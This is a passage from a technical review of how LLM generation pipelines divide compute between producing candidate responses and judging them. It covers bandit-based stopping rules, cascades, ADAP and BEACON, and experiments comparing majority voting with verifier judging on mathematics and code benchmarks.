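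They also built cascades in which a small model judges each prompt first and passes it to a larger model if it can't decide. The results below are for the same dataset with ten candidates per prompt and a target of 81% agreement:

| Judge | Method | Prompts decided | Splits in which the target was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | One step | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Two steps | 64% | 96% |
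| Qwen 7B, then 32B, then 72B | One step | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen 7B, then 32B, then 72B | Two steps | 78% | 93% |

Qwen2.5-72B's choices matched people's on 52% of prompts when it had to decide every one, and on 88% of the prompts it accepted under the two-step method.

If compute is proportional to parameters, the cascade uses about 84% as much compute as running the largest model on every prompt. Li and colleagues report that the largest model is used for under 30% of prompts, but they count only the prompts that the cascade decided. The largest model also has to judge the prompts that no model can decide, so it runs on about 43% of all prompts, and the 32-billion-parameter model runs on about 70%. The cascade decides more prompts than the largest model does alone, so it uses about 31% less compute per decision.

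The cascade still leaves 22% of prompts without a decision, and a preference pipeline would already have used compute to generate ten candidates for each. Dropping these prompts also biases the dataset towards prompts with an obvious winner. To set the thresholds, each test used a calibration set of about 1,500 prompts with human labels. A developer who changes the generating model may need to collect a new set, because the guarantee covers only candidates like those in the calibration set.

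## When should the pipeline draw a new candidate instead of judging again?

Bandit algorithms for a fixed pool decide which candidate to judge next. A language model can always write another response, so a pipeline also has to decide when to stop judging the responses it has and generate a new one. The choice depends on how the current candidates compare with a typical new one, and on how much compute it takes to generate a candidate relative to making one judgment.

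### Dropping a candidate after a bad verdict

In the simplest case, every candidate is either good or bad, and a judge passes or fails it with some random error. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, solve this problem for an unlimited supply of coins, some of which favour heads. Applied to responses, their rule gives each candidate a likelihood ratio, the probability of its verdicts if it is good divided by their probability if it is bad. The pipeline always judges the candidate with the highest ratio next. A fresh candidate has a ratio of 1, so the pipeline draws one as soon as the current candidate's ratio falls below 1. Chandrasekaran and Karp prove that no other rule needs fewer judgments on average.

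Suppose 20% of candidates are good, and the judge passes 80% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. Each pass then multiplies the ratio by 4 and each fail divides it by 4. If the pipeline accepts a candidate once its passes outnumber its fails by three, the ratio is 64 and the candidate is good with 94% probability. The table compares three ways to reach that accuracy:

| Rule | Judgments | Candidates | Compute at λ = 1 |
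|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each candidate three times, accept if it passes all three | 27.6 | 9.2 | 36.8 |
| Drop a candidate when its fails outnumber its passes | 12.1 | 6.3 | 18.4 |
| Drop a candidate when its fails lead by two | 17.4 | 5.0 | 22.4 |

The second rule uses half as much compute as the first because most bad candidates fail their first judgment and never get another.

Chandrasekaran and Karp count only coin flips, not the new coins. When generating a candidate also takes compute, it can be better to judge each one more times before dropping it. The third rule saves 1.2 candidates but needs 5.3 more judgments, so it is better only if generating a candidate takes more than about 4.3 times as much compute as a judgment (λ below 0.24). Yao and colleagues measured a λ of about 0.27, at which dropping a candidate early is still slightly better.

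Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, separate the judgments needed to find a good candidate from those needed to confirm it. The number needed to find one grows as 1/*g*, where *g* is the share of candidates that are good, while the number needed to confirm it grows only as the logarithm of the required reliability. So when good candidates are rare, nearly all judgments go toward finding one. A rule that judges every candidate a preset number of times needs more judgments, by a factor that grows as log(1/*g*), because it has to judge each bad candidate often enough to avoid mistaking it for a good one.

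Malloy and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule that doesn't require knowing what scores good candidates get. It resembles the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations, in which a radio telescope tests a frequency up to five times and moves on at the first reading below a threshold.

### How many candidates to open when quality varies

Real responses vary in quality by degrees. The infinitely-many-armed bandit is a version of best-arm identification with an unlimited supply of arms, whose quality is drawn from a distribution with a ceiling. In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2015) use β, the same parameter as in the even-split rates, to describe how rare near-best arms are. The chance that a new arm comes within ε of the ceiling is proportional to ε^β.

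Their algorithm, SiRI, chooses the number of arms from the total budget, pulls each once, and then divides the remaining pulls by confidence bounds, much as UCB-E does. It returns the arm with the most pulls. The best number of arms, and the resulting shortfall from the ceiling, follow from a short calculation. Let *n* be the number of candidates and *c* the total number of judgments:

1. The best of *n* candidates falls short of the ceiling by about *n*^(−1/β).
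2. About *n*ε^β candidates fall short by roughly ε. Ruling out each one takes about 1/ε² judgments, so together they need about *n*ε^(β−2).
3. If β is above 2, this number is largest for poor candidates, where ε is near 1. The total is then about *n*, so the pipeline can open nearly as many candidates as it has judgments, and its shortfall is about *c*^(−1/β).
4. If β is below 2, the number is largest for the near-best candidates, where ε is about *n*^(−1/β). The total is then about *n*^(2/β), so the pipeline can open only about *c*^(β/2) candidates, and its shortfall is about *c*^(−1/2).

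The rates change at β = 2 because the main difficulty changes. Above 2, good candidates are so rare that finding one uses most of the budget. Below 2, the pool soon contains many good candidates, and most judgments are used to tell them apart. In that case, no method can beat *c*^(−1/2), the error that would remain if a single candidate received every judgment. At β = 2, every level of quality needs about the same number of judgments, which adds a logarithmic factor.

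| β | Candidates opened | Budget needed to halve the error | The same, with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c*^0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2 | nearly *c* | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 | nearly *c* | 16 times | 64 times |
| 8 | nearly *c* | 256 times | 1,024 times |

The table omits logarithmic factors. Carpentier and Valko prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates, apart from logarithmic factors when β is 2 or more.

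This also explains Glynn's remark that abandoning poor points early nearly recovers the noise-free rate. An even split gives every point as many measurements as the best one. If a few measurements are enough to dismiss most points, nearly the whole budget can go on trying new ones, as it would without noise. Glynn's noise-free rate of *c*^(−2/*d*) is *c*^(−1/β) in this notation, the same as Carpentier and Valko's rate for β above 2. For β below 2, the remark can't hold, because random error in the judgments limits the rate to *c*^(−1/2). Glynn also points out that it is wasteful to measure even the most promising points much more precisely than the gap between the best point and the true peak.

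With ordinary budgets, the constants matter more than the rates. With the constant that Carpentier and Valko used in their simulations, SiRI draws 3 candidates for 100 judgments if β = 1 and 7 if β = 3. For 10,000 judgments, it draws 30 if β = 1 and 326 if β = 3. These formulas give little guidance for a pipeline with 20 judgments per prompt.

The right number also depends on β, which Carpentier and Valko estimate by drawing *c*^(1/4) candidates, judging each *c*^(1/4) times, and counting how many score close to the best one. For 10,000 judgments, this means ten candidates judged ten times each. The estimate improves only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it would make more sense to estimate β once for each type of prompt than for each prompt.

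The error can shrink faster when the judge only passes or fails responses and the best possible response always passes. Near-best responses then almost always pass, so a single fail is strong evidence against a candidate. The error can shrink as fast as 1/*c* when β is 1 or less.

Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, avoid β by setting a different target. They look for a candidate whose quality is within ε of the top share η of all candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ. A pipeline needs 29 candidates to be 95% sure of including one from the top tenth. The obvious method generates that many and then runs a best-arm algorithm, but it uses extra compute for reliability both to enlarge the pool and to choose from it. Gong and Sellke instead estimate the quality at the cut-off, then draw candidates one at a time and accept the first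 whose average score is clearly high enough. The number of judgments is proportional to log(1/δ)·log(1/η)/(ηε²), so halving the tolerance ε requires four times as many.

### A cheap score and an expensive check

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies pipelines in which a reward model scores every candidate and an exact checker, such as hidden tests for code, tests whether a candidate is correct. The pipeline stops at the first candidate that passes. Let *c*_rew be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, *c*_ver the cost of one check, and *h*(*R*) the probability that a candidate with score *R* passes.

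If *h* and the distribution of scores are known, the best policy can be found by comparing the expected compute for discarding a candidate and for checking it. Let *J* be the expected compute needed when starting afresh. Discarding a candidate therefore requires an expected *J*. Checking it uses *c*_ver and leaves an expected (1 − *h*)*J*, since the search starts again only if the check fails. Checking is worthwhile when *hJ* exceeds *c*_ver, that is, when *h* exceeds the threshold τ = *c*_ver/*J*.

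The best *J* makes the expected saving from one more candidate equal to the cost of generating it, which gives

$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(h(R)-\tau,\,0)\right] = \tau\, c_{\text{rew}}, \qquad J = \frac{c_{\text{ver}}}{\tau}$$

Dughmi and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal even among policies that store candidates for later. A candidate that is not worth checking now will not become worth checking later, because the expected compute needed to start over with a new one never changes.

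Suppose 20% of candidates score high and pass half the time, the other 80% pass 5% of the time, *c*_rew = 1 and *c*_ver = 4. If the threshold τ lies between 5% and 50%, the equation becomes 4 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ = 0.222 and the expected compute is 4/0.222 = 18. The pipeline generates ten candidates on average and checks the two that score high. If it checked every candidate, it would generate only 7.1 on average but use about 35.7 units of compute, because it would also run 7.1 checks.

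A low-scoring candidate is worth checking here only if the check takes less than about 56% of the compute needed to generate a candidate. Otherwise, generating another candidate is a better use of compute, because the low-scoring one will probably fail.

### Searching without knowing the pass rates

In practice, the pipeline knows neither *h* nor the distribution of scores for a new prompt. Dughmi and colleagues propose an algorithm called ADAP, which works in rounds of increasing size:

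1. Set a cost range for the round. The first range starts at the smaller of *c*_rew and *c*_ver and ends at twice that, and each later range is twice as high.
2. List the combinations of candidates and checks, both powers of two and with no more checks than candidates, whose cost falls in the range. If there are none, go to the next range.
3. Take the largest number of candidates and the largest number of checks that appear in the list. Generate twice that many new candidates, and allow six times that many checks.
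4. Rank all unchecked candidates by score, including those left from earlier rounds, and check them from the top. Stop at the first pass.
5. If nothing passes, start the next round.

In the worked example, the first range with any combinations runs from 4 to 8 units of compute. It contains one candidate with one check, which uses 5 units, and two candidates with one check, which use 6. ADAP therefore generates four candidates and allows six checks, enough to check all four.

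| Round | New candidates | Checks allowed | Chance of reaching the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 55% |
| 3 | 32 | 24 | 6% |

The expected compute is about 34, nearly twice the optimum of 18 and barely less than checking every candidate would take. ADAP is more useful when each check takes more compute or when prompts vary widely in difficulty, since it stops early on easy prompts and keeps searching on hard ones.

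Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected compute is never more than 154 times the optimum. The proof relies on the doubling. Once a round is large enough for the best score threshold, it fails at most 16% of the time, and the next round fails at most 2% of the time. The chance of needing another round falls much faster than the compute per round rises, and the earlier, smaller rounds add only a constant factor. The bound in the worked example is 2,772, which is too loose to estimate actual compute, but it holds for both easy and hard prompts.

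The guarantee assumes monotonicity, meaning that a higher score never makes a candidate less likely to pass. The scores can otherwise be badly calibrated, because ADAP uses only their order.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose all correct responses have the same score, which could be any of a thousand values. A policy given that score checks only the candidates that have it, but without this information a policy has to check many others. Dughmi and colleagues prove that if the relationship between scores and correctness can take any form, the worst-case compute is at least a quarter of *c*_ver/*c*_rew times the optimum. If a check takes a thousand times as much compute as a candidate, that is at least 250 times the optimum.

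### Results on mathematics and code

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on 60 problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students, and on medium and hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Small Qwen models wrote 512 solutions to each problem. In the main tests, the researchers counted each check as using ten times as much compute as generating a candidate.

The baseline was a fixed policy that generates the same number of candidates for every problem and checks the same number of top scorers. The cheapest fixed policy that solved every problem in all ten random orderings of the samples cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench:

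| | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Cost of the fixed policy that always succeeds | 5,330 | 4,102 |
| Success rate of the best fixed policy at ADAP's cost | 74% | 88% |
| Mean cost with the best numbers chosen in hindsight | 602 | 180 |

The savings are large partly because the baseline must use the same numbers on every easy problem as it needs to succeed on the hardest one. A preference pipeline can usually drop its hardest prompts, so the comparison at equal compute is more relevant to it. ADAP also did worse than a policy that knew each problem's pass rate in advance and sorted the problems into ten difficulty classes. That policy used about half as much compute as ADAP on HMMT and 63% as much on LiveCodeBench. A developer who has good difficulty estimates from earlier runs should use them.

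The tests also left out every problem with no correct answer among the 512 samples, which removed 33 of the 60 HMMT problems and 246 of the 329 programming problems. ADAP has no limit on its search, so it would run forever on a prompt the model can't solve. If it had generated and checked all 512 samples for each excluded problem, its mean compute over all the programming problems would have been about 4,400, more than the fixed policy's 4,102. On HMMT it would have been about 3,900, still below the fixed policy's 5,330. A pipeline that uses ADAP therefore needs a limit on compute per prompt, and that limit may affect total compute as much as the algorithm does.

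The assumed compute ratio of ten is unrealistic for the mathematics problems, where comparing a final answer with a known one takes almost no compute, though not for long test suites or proofs. As the ratio increased from 1 to 30, the saving over the fixed policy stayed similar on HMMT and rose from 3.6 times to 7.2 times on LiveCodeBench.

Monotonicity held better for code than for mathematics. Averaged over problems, a correct program scored higher than an incorrect one 87% of the time. For mathematics, the figure was only 60%, and on 30% of the problems the reward model ranked solutions no better than chance. ADAP still found a correct solution every time, because it keeps checking until one passes, but it used an average of 155 checks per problem.

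### Stopping when another candidate isn't worth generating

When the only judge is a reward model, judging the same candidate again adds nothing, so the only decision is whether to generate another candidate. This is an optimal stopping problem, which economists have long studied using the example of a shopper looking for a low price.

Suppose the scores follow a known normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the compute to generate a candidate is worth κ points of score. If the best score so far is *z*, another candidate with score *R* improves it by E[max(*R* − *z*, 0)] on average. The best policy is to stop as soon as this average improvement falls to κ or below. With κ = 0.1, that means accepting the first candidate that scores at least 0.90 above the mean.

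The policy generates about 5.5 candidates on average, and the accepted one scores 1.45 above the mean. Subtracting a penalty for the compute used in generation leaves a net gain of 0.90. The best fixed number of candidates, six, gives an average top score of 1.27 and a net gain of 0.67. Adaptive generation does better because it stops when an early candidate scores well and continues when the early candidates score poorly.

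*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to prompts whose score distribution is unknown. It generates three candidates and estimates the mean and spread from their scores. After each further candidate, it updates these estimates and looks up the value of continuing in a precomputed table. It stops when that value is too small to justify the compute for another candidate, or when it reaches a maximum number of candidates. It continues when the scores are widely spread and stops when they are similar or one is outstanding. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule is optimal for a developer who starts with no information about their mean and spread.

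Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with always generating 32 candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. They tested both methods on a set of mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4's. Both methods used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, and κ was 0.1.

| Generating model | Benchmark | BEACON's mean number of candidates | Result with BEACON | Result with 32 candidates |
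|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 15.8 | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 6.5 | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Mathematics | 5.0 | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 14.5 | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.8 | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.0 | 92.8% | 94.0% |

BEACON used 51–88% fewer candidates and lost between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. A smaller fixed number of candidates would achieve some of the same saving, since the top score rises slowly beyond the first few candidates. A second comparison gives stronger evidence for adaptive stopping. Wan and colleagues adjusted κ so that BEACON's average number of candidates matched the fixed number, and BEACON was more accurate.

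Generating candidates one at a time is slow for a single prompt. Generating them in batches of four made BEACON 2.3 times as fast but raised the average number of candidates from 15.8 to 17.2. As with elimination procedures, a preference pipeline can avoid most of the delay by working on many prompts in parallel.

Wan and colleagues also tried BEACON on preference data. Over seven rounds of DPO, Qwen2.5 7B wrote solutions to math problems, and the highest- and lowest-scoring solutions to each problem formed a pair. BEACON generated between 3 and 16 candidates per prompt, while the comparison method always generated 16. The trained models were about equally accurate, and BEACON needed fewer candidates in later rounds as the model became more consistent. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early, because BEACON also had a better judge. Its scores were adjusted using the known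 answers, for example by doubling a positive score if the answer was correct and halving it if it was wrong, while the comparison method used the reward model's raw scores.

All these methods treat a new candidate as another independent draw from the same model. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) instead uses the judge's detailed verdicts to guide further generation. It keeps the current best response, generates alternatives with complementary roles, and selects again by the original criteria. If guided candidates are better on average, the formulas here underestimate the value of generating, and a pipeline would have to measure by how much.

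### When the checker can be wrong

ADAP stops at the first pass, which is safe only if a pass means the response is correct. Suppose the checker wrongly passes a share *f* of bad candidates and correctly passes a share *t* of good ones. If a share *g* of the candidates it checks are good, Malloy and colleagues' formula for the chance that the accepted candidate is bad becomes

$$\frac{f(1-g)}{f(1-g)+t\,g}$$

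The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but it doesn't make a response that passes more likely to be correct.

With *f* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.9, 10% of accepted responses are wrong if half the checked candidates are good, as among the high scorers in the worked example. If the pipeline checks every candidate, *g* is 0.14 and 41% of accepted responses are wrong. On a hard prompt where only 1% of candidates are good, 92% are wrong. Searching until a candidate passes therefore gives the highest share of wrong responses on hard prompts, where an adaptive method uses the most compute.

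If the checker's errors are random, checking a response again after it passes can catch errors that the first check missed. In the worked example, requiring two passes reduces the share of wrong responses from 10% to 1.2% and raises the expected compute from 18 to about 27. If the errors are systematic, the second check gives the same verdict and the share stays at 10%.

BEACON has a related problem, because it treats a point of score as a point of quality. Suppose the judge's reliability is ρ = 0.5 and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that scores one standard deviation higher is then only 0.5 points better on average. With κ = 0.1, the best policy stops once a candidate scores at least 0.49 standard deviations above the mean, which takes 3.2 candidates on average and yields a net gain of 0.25. A pipeline that doesn't adjust for reliability continues until one scores 0.90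 above the mean, generating 5.5 candidates on average for a net gain of only 0.18. A developer can correct for this by dividing κ by ρ, which requires measuring the judge's reliability among candidates for the same prompt. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated reward model can lead to poor stopping decisions.

### When the aim is a pair

A preference pair also needs a rejected response, which these methods don't look for. In the worked example with an exact checker, the first check passes half the time, and then the pipeline has no response known to be wrong. It can use a low-scoring candidate without checking it, which gives a wrong label 5% of the time. Checking that candidate as well raises the expected compute for a pair from 18 to about 20. Occasionally the first candidate generated passes, and the pipeline has to generate another to reject.

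On easy prompts, failures are rare. If 95% of candidates pass, an unguided search for a failure takes 20 candidates on average. The threshold policy works equally well for finding failures, with *h* as the probability of failing, so the pipeline should check the lowest-scoring candidates first. It could also draw the rejected response from a weaker model, as Olmo 3 did for half its pairs.

A developer who wants the widest gap should usually generate more candidates than one who wants only a good chosen response, because a new candidate can widen the gap by being either the best or the worst so far. With known normal scores, a reliable judge and κ = 0.1, the search for the best response stops once a candidate scores at least 0.90 above the mean. If the best candidate is 0.90 above the mean and the worst is 0.90 below it, another candidate is expected to widen the gap by 0.2, which is twice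 κ. The pipeline should continue until the expected increase in the gap falls to 0.1, for example when the best candidate is 1.25 above the mean and the worst is 1.25 below it.

BEACON's stopping rule tracks only the top score. If one of the first three candidates is outstanding, it may stop before the pool contains a clearly worse response. It also stops when all the scores are similar, which saves compute but leaves a pair with little contrast. A pipeline that filters out pairs with small gaps, as LLM-jp-4 does, would then discard the prompt after generating and scoring its candidates. If the developer needs only a correct label, the pipeline can stop as soon as any two candidates' scores are far enough apart that their order is unlikely to be wrong.

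## What have experiments found when both costs are counted?

The formulas so far assume that quality and judge error follow convenient distributions, which may not hold for real models. Researchers can test this directly on questions with known answers by trying many splits of a budget and counting how often the chosen answer is right. Singhi and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. Their formula, *C* = *n*(1 + λ*m*), counts the compute for both candidates and judgments.

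The experiments compared judging with majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and a program picks the most common final answer. Majority voting uses no judge, so the whole compute budget goes to generating candidates. In the judged method, a language model checks each candidate step by step and ends with a yes or no. It repeats the check *m* times per candidate, and the program picks the candidate with the highest average probability of "yes".

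In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B generated up to 256 candidates for each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of school competition mathematics. The judge was the same model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's written gradings, and it checked each candidate up to 32 times.

### Why equal numbers of candidates are misleading

Earlier studies compared judging and voting at equal numbers of candidates, which makes judging look efficient because it leaves out the judge's compute. With 32 judgments per candidate, judging needs only a quarter as many candidates to match voting. But at λ = 2, each of those candidates takes 65 units of compute instead of 1, so judging takes about 16 times as much compute as voting for the same result.

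Singhi and colleagues then plotted accuracy against total compute for several values of *m*. Voting was better at low budgets, and judging needed 8 times as much compute to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 candidates. Judging eventually did 3.8% better, with 128 times as much compute. The pattern was similar for other models and benchmarks, including AIME, a harder mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

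| Model | Judge | Benchmark | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
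| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double | 256 times |

Most of these gains amount to very few problems. On the 128 MATH problems, 3.8% is about five problems and 1.7% is about two. A gain of 2.5% is fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions and less than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The multiples of compute are approximate because λ came from the limits on response length, not from measured lengths.

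Judge quality mattered a great deal. Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter judge needed up to 16 times as much compute to match the accuracy of the fine-tuned version, even though its judgments were half as long. In most cases, good results required at least 32 judgments per candidate, which Singhi and colleagues read as a sign that single judgments were noisy.

Judging also helped more on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. When a model usually gets a problem wrong, its most common answer is probably wrong too, and adding more votes won't fix that. A good judge can still pick out a rare correct answer.

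### How the best split grows with the budget

Singhi and colleagues also measured how the best number of candidates and judgments changes with the budget:

1. Fix the number of candidates, increase the number of judgments, and plot the success rate against compute.
2. Repeat this for other numbers of candidates, and smooth the curves.
3. At each budget, find the curve with the highest success rate and note its number of candidates.
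4. Fit a power law to these numbers.
5. Do the same for judgments, with one curve for each number of judgments per candidate.

For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the best number of candidates grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of judgments per candidate as *C*^0.39. These are close to the 0.6 and 0.4 that the theory of even splits gives for β = 3. Two other models gave somewhat different exponents:

| Model and judge | Candidates grow as | Judgments of each grow as | With ten times the budget |
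|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | *C*^0.57 | *C*^0.39 | 3.7 times the candidates, 2.5 times the judgments of each |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned judge | *C*^0.75 | *C*^0.32 | 5.6 times the candidates, 2.1 times the judgments of each |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | *C*^0.69 | *C*^0.43 | 4.9 times the candidates, 2.7 times the judgments of each |

Suppose the best split for some budget is 16 candidates judged 8 times each, which takes 272 units at λ = 2. With ten times the budget, or 2,720 units, the first row would give 59 candidates judged 20 times each, for 2,419 units. The second row would give 90 candidates judged 17 times each, for 3,150 units. Neither total is exactly 2,720 because the fits for candidates and judgments are separate.

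Judging takes a growing share of the compute, from 94% in the smaller split to about 98% in the larger one, which has 59 candidates. The share rises even though the number of candidates grows faster than the number of judgments per candidate, because each new candidate also has to be judged.

The exponents give only the rate of growth, so a developer still has to find the best split at one budget by experiment. All three fits use MATH, and the main figures come from a single model. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger judge could change both the exponents and the starting point.

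### Later tests with reasoning models

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, counting the operations for processing input as well as generating output. Generating 32 candidates for an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. Checking each candidate once with Heimdall, a reasoning judge built from the same model, took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶, so λ was about 1.55. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scored all 32 candidates using 2% of the compute needed to generate them.

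Choosing the reward model's top-scoring candidate gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for voting, which chooses the most common answer. Adding up the reward model's scores for each distinct answer combined the two signals and raised accuracy to 68.8%. Averaging the scores and penalising rare answers gave 69.1%.

The reasoning judge did best with two judgments per candidate, but it was still less accurate than combining votes with reward-model scores at every compute budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. That many operations can generate about 35 candidates without judging them, or about nine with two judgments each. Montgomery and colleagues explain that a judge can't select a correct answer that the model never wrote, and can't improve on the majority answer when it is already right.

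No published study appears to have refitted the exponents with a reasoning model. Montgomery and colleagues found, consistent with earlier results, that a small compute budget is better used to generate more candidates. But their best number of judgments was two, compared with the 32 that older, weaker judges needed.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate form of judging on 100 GPQA questions. One model rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, judges check the steps, and the system certifies the answer or declines. The process used an average of 44,761 output tokens per question, about as many as eight ordinary attempts.

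The system certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right. Voting over eight attempts and keeping the 35 questions with the most agreement gave 82.9% accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 percentage points, so the test can't show which method is better. If the tokens read were also counted, voting could have used nineteen attempts. With thirty attempts, which used 1.57 times the system's total tokens, voting accepted 41% of questions and was right on 92.7% of those.

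The system used much of its compute on attempts that were never judged. In a separate run with a weaker configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems failed because the model couldn't produce a valid chain of steps. Developers who use elaborate judging should check how much compute goes to judgments and how much goes to attempts that fail before judging.

### Repeating a question or asking a different one

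In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) tested whether five judgments are more useful when each is based on a different criterion. Eight candidates compete in a knockout tournament. In each match, five judges compare two candidates, each on one criterion such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and the candidate with more votes advances. Every judge sees the pair in both orders, so the seven matches take 70 calls.

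The table gives results for candidates from GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as judge. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. The first chess task asks for a legal move and the second for a good one, which a chess engine scores in pawns.

| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves | Good chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 1.87 |
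| Tournament, one general judgment per match | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% | 1.31 |
| Tournament, five general judgments per match | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% | 1.52 |
| Approval of each candidate on five criteria | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% | 1.86 |
| Tournament, comparison on five criteria | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 1.98 |

On the four tasks with right answers, asking the same general question five times instead of once added 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the five repeats with five different criteria added another 4.0 to 13.3 points with the same number of calls. Repeating a judgment repeats many of its mistakes, which different criteria are less likely to share.

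Approving candidates one at a time takes only 40 calls, each covering one candidate instead of two. For long candidates, the tournament uses about 3.5 times as many input tokens.

The table doesn't compare voting and judging at equal compute, because both had only eight candidates. Giving voting more candidates might have narrowed the gap in mathematics. It probably wouldn't have helped with legal chess moves, where a single attempt succeeded 57.3% of the time and the majority answer was right less often.

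Guan and Du also counted how often the pool contained no correct candidate and how often the tournament missed a correct one. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2 on HMMT, 57% of problems had no correct candidate and the tournament missed a correct one on only 1.1%, so better judging could hardly help. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the tournament missed a correct candidate on 13.7% of questions, so better judging could help considerably. Developers can run the same count on prompts with an exact checker before deciding whether to increase compute for generating or judging.

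*V1* (2026) also found that comparing candidates in pairs works well. On hard programming problems, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 40.2% of single attempts. When it generated 16 candidates and compared them in pairs, using three times the basic verification budget, it solved 63.9% of the problems.

Another alternative to running the judge repeatedly is to let it reason for longer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether models can find the wrong steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, while sampling many low-effort verdicts in parallel had little effect.

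### Calibrating repeated votes

When repeated judgments disagree, the usual rule is to take the majority. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, show that this wastes information. A reasoning judge compares responses A and B several times, half the time in each order, and can answer A, B or tie. If *v_A*, *v_B* and *v_0* are the numbers of votes for each and *m* is their total, the method calculates

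$$s = \tfrac12\ln\frac{v_A+1}{v_B+1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{v_0+1}{m+1}$$

A vote of 5 to 4 gives *s* = 0.09 and a vote of 9 to 0 gives *s* = 1.15, although the majority is the same. The method then sets the probabilities of the three possible verdicts in the proportions

$$P(A) : P(B) : P(\text{tie}) = e^{a_1 s} : e^{-a_1 s} : e^{a_2 + a_3 t}$$

It fits the three constants on a small set of labelled pairs and picks the verdict with the smallest expected error. Calling a tie when one response is better counts as an error of 1, and preferring the wrong response counts as 2.

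The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on four parts of RewardBench 2, a test for judges, and on Chinese–English translations:

| Task | Majority of 4 | Majority of 12 | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Precise instructions | 55.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
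| Translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

Four calibrated votes were more accurate than a majority vote of twelve on all eight tasks in the study. On all six parts of RewardBench 2, tripling the votes made the majority slightly less accurate. This may be because a larger vote reflects the judge's biases more consistently, including any tendency to avoid ties.

Dadkhahi and colleagues counted only judge calls because the responses already existed. If each vote takes as much compute as generating one response, generating and judging a pair takes as much as generating 6 responses with four votes, or 14 with twelve. Calibrated accuracy levelled off at about twelve votes on most tasks. The benefit of adding labelled pairs to the calibration set mostly ended after 60 to 80 pairs.

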